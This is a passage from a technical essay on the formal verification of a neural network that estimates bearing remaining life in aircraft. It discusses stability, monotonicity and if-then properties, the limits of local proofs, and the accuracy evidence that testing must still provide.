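In the benchmark, $\delta$ ranges from 5% to 40% and $S$ contains between 2 and 16 readings. These ranges suit brief disturbances better than a drifting sensor, which would change all 20 of its readings in a window of 20 time steps. The benchmark uses the word "robustness" for this property, whereas Cofer uses it only for behaviour near the edge of the operating domain, so an assessor has to read the formula as well as the property's name.

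Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, gives a more general form, with a lower limit $l(x)$ and an upper limit $u(x)$ for each recorded input. For a single output it is

$$\max_{z\in\Omega}\;\max\big(f(z)-u(x),\;l(x)-f(z)\big)\le 0$$

where $\Omega$ contains the permitted disturbed inputs. This form suits remaining life because the limits need not be symmetrical. An engineer could let noise raise the estimate by only 40 hours but lower it by 150.

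*Monotonicity* means that more damage must not lead to a longer estimated life. If $v$ shifts a damage indicator upwards, the local version is

$$f(x+s\,v)\le f(x)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } s_{\max}$$

The benchmark uses shifts of between 5% and 20%. Because this version compares every shifted input with the same starting point, it allows an estimate that falls from 500 hours to 300 and then climbs back to 450 as the damage grows. Ruling that out requires comparing two inputs that can both vary, which requires two copies of the network. Ladner and colleagues note that the competition's old property format could not express several applications of one network. Version 2.0 of the format, released in 2026, can handle several networks in one property.

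Monotonicity can also refer to the indicator's own readings. Kirov and colleagues note in a footnote that they use the term in one place for the sequence of values within a time window. Bearing wear seldom reverses, so a realistic disturbance might have to keep the sequence rising. This requirement excludes many patterns that would be allowed if each reading only had to stay within its own limits.

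*If-then* properties state what the estimate should be under known conditions:

$$z\in R\;\Rightarrow\;a\le f(z)\le b$$

For instance, if all the damage indicators are in their highest range $R$, the estimated life must be between 0 and 250 hours. Wider input ranges make the property harder to verify.

### From all inputs to the test points

A requirement such as monotonicity should hold for every input, but no current tool can completely check an input space with hundreds of dimensions. Kirov and colleagues therefore replaced each global property with local properties around the points in the test dataset. They wrote these as linear constraints and gave them to an existing verification tool.

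The method combines two steps to settle more cases. *Abstract interpretation*, a family of methods that includes the interval and linear bounds described earlier, can prove a property. *Simulation-based falsification* runs the network on many disturbed inputs to look for a violation. If the bounds are too wide to prove the property and the simulations find no violation, the case stays open, and the developer cannot count it as evidence of safety until it is settled.

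Kirov and colleagues report that their numerical results confirm that the approach is applicable, and EASA says that the demonstrations provided concrete evidence. These conclusions are about the method and do not show that the estimator is safe. EASA also says that scaling the tools is an unsolved problem, especially for models with many inputs.

The weakest step is the reduction from global to local properties. Kirov and colleagues leave it to future work to gather empirical evidence that the reduction is feasible and to calculate how good an approximation it is. Until then, the proofs don't cover the inputs between test points, just as those for the fuel-injection network don't. If the test data lack a certain kind of bearing damage, the proofs will probably miss it too.

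### What a useless network can pass

A network that always returns 1,000 hours passes the stability check, because noise doesn't change its output. It also passes the monotonicity check, because its estimate never rises as damage grows. The engineer could exclude this network by requiring the estimate to fall by some minimum amount as damage grows.

A constant offset is harder to exclude, because checks that only compare the network's outputs with each other cannot detect it. If 500 hours were added to every estimate from an accurate network, the differences between its outputs would stay the same, so every proof of stability and monotonicity would remain valid. But a bearing with 90 hours left would get an estimate of about 590 hours, and under the invented maintenance rule it would stay in the aircraft until it failed.

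The if-then example above would detect it, because an estimate of 590 hours lies outside the permitted range of 0 to 250. Such properties are the most valuable of the three for safety, but engineers can set a narrow range only where they already know roughly how long a bearing will last. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, classify stability and monotonicity as non-functional requirements, which fits this analysis because the estimator's function is to predict when the bearing will fail.

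Too much stability can be harmful. Suppose that when a bearing's surface begins to break up, one indicator rises by 30% and the remaining life drops from 2,000 hours to 300. If a proof shows that changes of up to 40% in this indicator move the estimate by at most 100 hours, the estimate cannot reflect the drop unless other signals change too. The engineer therefore has to base $\delta$ on the sensor's noise and keep it below the smallest change that indicates damage. The benchmark probably includes its largest values of $\delta$ to make the problems harder for the tools.

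### The accuracy evidence a proof needs

A stability proof becomes useful for safety when the engineer knows the true remaining life $y$ at the same point. The overestimate under noise is then at most

$$f(z)-y\le\big(f(x)-y\big)+\varepsilon$$

Suppose a bearing has 90 hours left, the network estimates 150, and the proven $\varepsilon$ is 40 hours. Noise within the stated set can then raise the estimate to at most 190 hours. The airline would still replace the bearing in time, because 190 is below 250. The first term on the right has to be measured, because no verifier can supply it.

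Measuring the estimator's error requires bearings that have run to failure and were not used in training. The test report should list overestimates and underestimates separately and give the largest overestimate in the last 100 hours of each bearing's life. It should also break the results down by type of damage and operating conditions, because a network trained on slow surface wear may fail to recognise a cracked cage.

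Each bearing counts as roughly one trial, however many readings it supplies. If a network is tested on 20 bearings and never dangerously overestimates remaining life, the rule for tests without failures gives 95% confidence only that it fails for fewer than about 14% of bearings. Service also provides less of this evidence when the network works well, because airlines replace the bearings before they fail.

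Collins has since worked on proving accuracy itself. MathWorks' *Top 10 Countdown*, introducing a talk by Arthur Clavière of Collins, describes software that divides the input space into regions at various resolutions and tries to prove for each region that the network's error stays below a threshold. The method is for networks that approximate functions with a few well-defined, bounded inputs. It would not suit a bearing-life estimator, because there would be far too many inputs and nobody knows the correct output between the recorded histories.

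### What followed by 2026

The estimator has been used longest as a test problem for verification software. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) shows that Collins contributed it to the annual competition before the ForMuLA report came out, and it has been in every edition since. Kirov and Rollini published the trained networks, the test data and the procedures for generating new properties, so other researchers can repeat the checks.

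In 2026 the estimator was in the competition's main track, which requires votes from at least half of the participating teams. The rules allow six hours in total for all problems in a benchmark, so the problems have to be small enough for repeated automatic checking. The types of property checked have not changed since 2022. Better scores on them show that the verification tools have improved, but add no evidence about how accurately the network predicts failures.

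Regulators used the project mainly as input for further research. EASA planned to use the results in the MLEAP project, but MLEAP evaluated its methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, drone collision avoidance and visual inspection, and did not include a bearing estimator.

Another line of work builds the desired properties into the model. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes a jet-engine model with 13 inputs and 333 grouped rules. The model calculates remaining life in a way that prevents the estimate from rising as the estimated damage grows, and its formulas are simple enough for a solver to handle without approximation. The paper reports no solver run and makes no certification claim. It also states that the model's end-of-life rule does not cover failures that the inputs do not register. A bearing estimator has the same limit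 if a bearing can fail before its vibration changes.

Airline maintenance companies already use predictive software. El Mir and colleagues cite Lufthansa Technik's Aviatar platform, which helps avoid up to 30% of unscheduled removals, and a system from Air France and KLM that analyses engine data to predict failures. They describe neither as a formally verified neural estimator. The published accounts of the Collins network do not mention certification approval or use in airline service.
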